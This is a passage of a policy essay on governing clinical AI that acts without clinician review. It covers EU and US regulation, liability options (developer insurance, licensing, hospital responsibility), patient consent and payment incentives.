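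The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this makes busy clinicians ultimately responsible for systems whose reasoning they can't see. Developers also have less reason to remove an error if they can assume that a doctor will catch it. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises medical software companies, calls the clinician a "crutch" that lets manufacturers pass risk to their users. In a *Lancet* viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) describes the review as more symbolic than protective.

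These arguments are about incentives, and none measures how much less care developers take when a doctor signs off. Developers can also still be sued for defective products. Still, the argument comes from doctors and doesn't depend on AI being better than they are. Even if the AI were mediocre, it would be unfair to blame a doctor for an error they had no realistic chance of catching.

### Price's case for testing AI without a specialist

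In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Nicholson Price argues that governance leaves too much to clinicians and that regulators should change what they test. He divides governance into central review by bodies such as the FDA, local review by the hospital, and whatever is left to the clinician. One of his examples is an algorithm for detecting pneumonia that did well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor could hardly discover this from one X-ray, but a regulator or hospital could by testing the algorithm at several sites.

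In an interview with Michigan Law, Price adds that a specialist's review can defeat the purpose of the AI. If an ophthalmologist must confirm every answer, a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work is of little use to a town that doesn't have one.

The Regulatory Review describes his plan as having two stages. While clinicians stay in the loop, regulators and hospitals should give them a defined and limited job, with training and support. "Make sure the AI is right" is too broad for anyone to do, so the job should be as specific as "check the dose against the kidney test." In the longer term, developers should test AI with minimal help from clinicians, in conditions like those of a clinic with few experts, and auditors should check random samples after release.

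The 2018 eye-screening trial, in which ordinary clinic staff took the photographs, is close to what Price wants. But his plan leaves open who compensates the patient when a well-tested system makes a mistake.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

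Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every medical output. Only certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, need at least two people to confirm a result separately. A hospital could therefore comply by closely supervising an autonomous system, provided the overseers had enough information and power to intervene. Regulators and courts have not yet said how much supervision is enough.

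Most medical AI will be high-risk. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that the category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act also lists some stand-alone uses. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for both groups, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports:

| System | Example | High-risk duties apply from |
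|---|---|---|
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | Software that reads chest X-rays | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone use on the Act's list | Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Device that its maker may certify alone | Some simple, low-risk devices | Usually never |

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems, though device law does. Stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from it unless someone substantially modifies them. Those used by public authorities will have until August 2030 to comply. This gives companies a reason to leave old triage tools unchanged when they should improve them.

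The rules for devices may change again before 2028. Industry groups wanted device law alone to cover medical AI, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) concedes that they lost that argument in May. But a reform of device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text when it voted on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform is not yet law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies that would lose business from fewer checks, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could endanger patients.

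Compensation rules will change under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A patient injured by defective AI can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. A wrong answer doesn't automatically make the software defective, so courts will have to decide how many errors a safe product may make.

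### What American law requires

In the United States, the federal government regulates medical devices and the states regulate the practice of medicine. Software that diagnoses or prescribes on its own may fall under both.

A company that sells diagnostic software generally has to show the FDA that the product is safe and effective for a stated use, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, 2025).

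Under a 2016 law, decision-support software needs no authorisation if it advises health professionals rather than patients, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance interprets these conditions more loosely than its 2022 guidance, which required software to offer a choice of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

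The exemption gives developers a strong reason to keep a clinician in the loop, whether or not the clinician catches any errors. A program that recommends prescription renewals to a doctor may never need the FDA's permission. If the same program sent the renewals itself, it would lose the exemption and might need years of evidence.

General-purpose chatbots mostly avoid FDA review because the rules depend on what the maker intends the product to do. A company that advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs authorisation, but one that sells a general assistant usually doesn't, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, indicated that the agency would not try to regulate software that only provides information, such as ChatGPT. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises Bressman and colleagues' objection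 that language models used in clinical practice probably meet the legal definition of a device but remain largely unregulated.

States decide who may practise medicine. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that their laws on licensing and prescribing assume a human practitioner, which is why Doctronic needed Utah's waiver. Some states have gone further and written a human decision into law:

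- **California** has barred health insurers since 2025 from using AI to deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must decide.
- **Illinois** has barred AI since August 2025 from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates.
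- **Texas** has required practitioners since September 2025 to review records that they create with diagnostic AI, and to tell patients that they use it.

California's law applies to refusals, so insurers can presumably still let software approve requests quickly. This makes sense because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. The Illinois law is much broader, and would stop a therapy chatbot from working alone even if trials showed it helped.

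Federal law requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner "licensed by law" to give the drug. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a federal bill, would let AI qualify if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that the bill doesn't specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review anything. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025, as a similar one had in 2023. It has not become law, and will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first. Utah's later phases may be open to a federal challenge until Congress or a court settles whether AI can prescribe, because a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

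The White House could also put pressure on the states. A December 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome. But as the health economist Alon Bergman pointed out to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an executive order can't override state law unless Congress gives it that effect.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

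If no clinician reviews the decision, responsibility could fall on the developer, on a licensed AI system and whoever stands behind it, or on the hospital that uses it:

| | Developer liability with insurance | A licence for clinical AI | Hospital responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, through premiums that it adds to the price | The developer, through fees; compensation still needs separate rules | The hospital, through its own insurance and monitoring |
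| Who can stop the system | The developer; an insurer can withdraw cover | The licensing body, for every site | The hospital, at its own site |
| Main incentive | Prevent errors that lead to claims | Pass the tests and stay within the permitted scope | Test and monitor locally |
| Main weakness | Most injured patients never claim | Passing tests may not mean safe care | Small hospitals lack staff and data |

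### Developer liability and insurance

Making developers liable for errors puts the cost on the party that can correct the software for everyone. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for it and carry insurance, according to Penultimate, an investor's newsletter. Digital Diagnostics already does so for its eye-screening system, and Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Developers can still use contracts to pass the risk back to users, and Utah has objected to liability disclaimers in Doctronic's terms.

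Insurance also puts a price on errors. Suppose the average successful claim costs $500,000 and one renewal in 100,000 leads to one. Claims alone would then cost $5 per renewal, more than the $4 that Doctronic charged at launch. Cutting that to 40 cents would require no more than one successful claim per 1.25 million renewals. An insurer that understood this would pay close attention to which drugs are on the list.

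An insurer would find it hard to set a premium with little evidence. After 250 reviews without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. The insurer might respond by charging a high premium, capping what it pays or excluding the riskiest drugs. A start-up could go bankrupt after a few large claims, which is a good argument for making cover compulsory. The Cicero Institute's model state bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would require autonomous services to have malpractice cover and a bond.

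Most harm from negligence also never leads to a lawsuit. A 1991 study of New York hospitals by Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. The share could be even lower with unreviewed AI, since a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never suspect the software that renewed their prescription. A developer that cared only about claims would work on dramatic errors and neglect those that patients are unlikely to notice.

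### A licence for clinical AI

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Zeke Emanuel proposed a licence in *JAMA* in spring 2026, a few months before the essay in which Emanuel argued for AI without a reviewer. Their *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) covers agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In the Penn LDI interview, Bergman explains how it would work at a rural health centre that has lost most of its physicians:

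1. The AI takes the three-part US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialist exams, and has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works at the centre under supervision, like a newly qualified doctor, while clinicians review a set number of cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
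4. The licence expires after a year or two unless the AI qualifies again, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would use developers' fees to run the scheme, and its certificates would bind the states. States would still set rules on scope, supervision and insurance coverage.

The exam is the weakest part, because written questions don't test whether the AI will notice that a patient has left out a symptom. The supervised period is much more informative, but a centre with hardly any physicians would struggle to find reviewers. Bressman and colleagues, who proposed a similar licence in 2025, would hold the supervised period at accredited "implementation centers" instead. That solves the staffing problem, but the AI would qualify with different patients and equipment than the rural centre has. Remote reviewers might be a reasonable compromise.

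It is also harder to say who holds the licence for an AI than for a doctor. One company may build the underlying model, a second adapt it and a third add software that connects it to the pharmacy. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the 2025 proposal, names this as a problem, along with finding regulators with enough expertise. A company can also replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor's knowledge changes slowly, so a licence would have to specify which changes cancel it.

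A licence doesn't by itself decide who compensates patients. According to a table of the 2025 proposal on Penn LDI's site, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted licences and higher-risk functions. The developer would be liable where the AI has more autonomy, as with lower-risk functions. Doctors would therefore remain liable for the most dangerous work, where Toro-Tobon and colleagues' objection matters most. But developers would have to accept liability to offer autonomy, so they would probably ask for it only where they trusted the product.

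Licensing has drawn a good deal of political interest. AI companies are lobbying for a single national licence to avoid following different rules in every state, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. The Cicero Institute proposes that states issue the licence, with tiers based on how autonomous the AI is and how serious the patient's condition is. A national licence would be cheaper, but if its standard were too low, it would affect every state at once.

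### Hospital responsibility

A hospital chooses the AI, connects it to hospital records and decides how many staff oversee it. Of the three, only the hospital can stop the system within minutes when there is a local fault. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper that names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A hospital controls at least the last three, so it is fairer to hold the hospital responsible for them than a doctor on a night shift.

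Bergman wants hospitals to test every tool on their own patients, whatever the vendor reports, and cites a sepsis model from the health records company Epic. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested that model in 2021, it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) describes recommendations from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. The recommendations include regular bias audits, training for each role and documentation for every tool.

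But a hospital can be responsible for things it doesn't control. Patients have sued Sharp, a California health system, over an AI scribe that recorded their appointments. According to EisnerAmper, an advisory firm, they allege that Sharp couldn't have recordings deleted when patients objected, because the vendor controlled how long it kept them. A hospital can ask for that control in its contract, but a small clinic has little bargaining power against a large software company.

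Fear of liability can also make hospitals too cautious. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, warn that this fear may discourage them from trying tools that would prevent errors, as older decision-support software did. If a hospital must pay all the damages, the obvious way to protect itself is to have a doctor sign off on every decision.

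The three approaches work better together, with each kind of error assigned to whoever could most easily have prevented it. If an update makes the AI worse at every site, the developer should pay. If a hospital connects a camera that the authorisation doesn't allow, the hospital should pay. A doctor who ignores a case that the AI escalated should answer for that case, but not for the thousands that the AI completed alone. A licence could require this division in advance, along with a record of every decision so that investigators can tell which error occurred. Some cases will still be hard to divide. For these, the law could let the patient claim the full amount from either company, so that the patient doesn't have to wait while two insurers argue over the split.

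### Consent and the right to a human decision

Patients should know when no clinician will review a decision about them. Their consent can't replace the other safeguards, because even a patient who reasonably chooses a faster prescription renewal over a doctor's attention can't judge how often the AI misses an unsafe request. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), an earlier version of its proposal, calls for explicit informed consent. To give it, the patient would need to be told what the AI checks, what information it lacks, who pays if it is wrong and how to reach a doctor instead.

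EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means with legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of treatment would probably qualify. A fully automated decision that uses health data is generally allowed only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for a person to intervene. In their guidance, EU regulators say that this person must have the authority to change the decision, and that token involvement doesn't count. The United States has no general equivalent, though Utah's agreement lets patients ask for a physician at any point.

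A right to a human decision is worth little if patients have to wait three months for one. A clinic that takes this right seriously has to keep enough doctors for the patients who choose one. That reduces the savings from using the AI, but those doctors could also take over some of its work if the clinic had to switch it off.

### How payment decides whether anyone offers it

A clinic may avoid unsupervised AI because nobody pays for it. Suppose an insurer pays $40 for a short appointment to renew a prescription, and the doctor's time costs $25, so the clinic earns $15. If the AI handles the renewal for $2 and the insurer pays only for a clinician's work, the clinic loses $2. If the insurer instead paid a fixed yearly amount per patient, the clinic would save $23 per renewal by using the AI. Two clinics with the same software and the same safety record could therefore make opposite decisions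 because they are paid differently.

Where insurance won't pay, companies can charge patients directly, as Doctronic does. Most people can afford its $4 charge per renewal, but more complex services would cost more, and patients with little money might have to go without. The Cicero Institute warns that the gap in coverage pushes AI services towards cash payment. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a conservative association of state legislators, would recognise autonomous AI as a new type of provider that could receive state funds.

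A billing code alone doesn't ensure that medical AI is widely used. US clinics have had one since 2021 for retinal images that AI interprets without a physician, yet very few patients get the test. Paying per test also rewards clinics for volume, whether or not patients see a specialist afterwards. In ACCESS, a ten-year trial with a start date of July 2026, Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, ties payment for managing conditions such as high blood pressure partly to whether patients' results improve. This rewards clinics for using AI that works, but also for choosing patients who are likely to improve anyway.

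If AI becomes much cheaper than doctors, an insurer may eventually cover only the AI for routine care and charge patients extra for a doctor. The right to a human decision would then exist mainly for people who can afford it, unless the law also required insurers to cover it.

### The AMA and ACP position

The American College of Physicians (ACP) has held since 2024 that AI should complement physicians' decisions, not replace them, and the AMA's 2026 policy is similar. Most doctors seem to agree. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight.

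The best argument for these limits is accountability. A patient knows who their doctor is, the doctor can lose their licence, and a medical board can investigate. No replacement for these forms of accountability is fully in place, and American courts have hardly begun to consider the alternatives. Until one is, removing the doctor from the decision could leave an injured patient with nobody to hold responsible.

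Some critics dismiss calls for a doctor's review as doctors protecting their income, and the Cicero Institute's bill states that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. Doctors do have a financial interest in requiring review, and AI companies have one in avoiding it. The stronger objection is that some patients have no doctor. Bergman argues that AI which only assists clinicians can't expand care beyond what the available clinicians can supervise or close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. A patient about to run out of blood pressure tablets may get no renewal unless an AI can issue one without review. Requiring a doctor for every decision protects this patient from the AI's errors, but it can also leave their blood pressure untreated and raise their risk of a stroke.

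The reply is most convincing for tasks where the AI has good evidence behind it and the wait for a doctor is long. It is much weaker for a well-staffed hospital that wants to cut costs, or for a drug that nobody has tested the AI on. It also doesn't answer the ACP's demand for independent evidence on Utah's renewals, because a patient without a doctor has even less chance of noticing that the software is wrong. But the AMA's own policy on developers' liability assumes that some AI will be autonomous. If the developer accepts liability, an insurer covers it and a regulator can stop the system, the patient can hold someone responsible even if a doctor doesn't sign every renewal.
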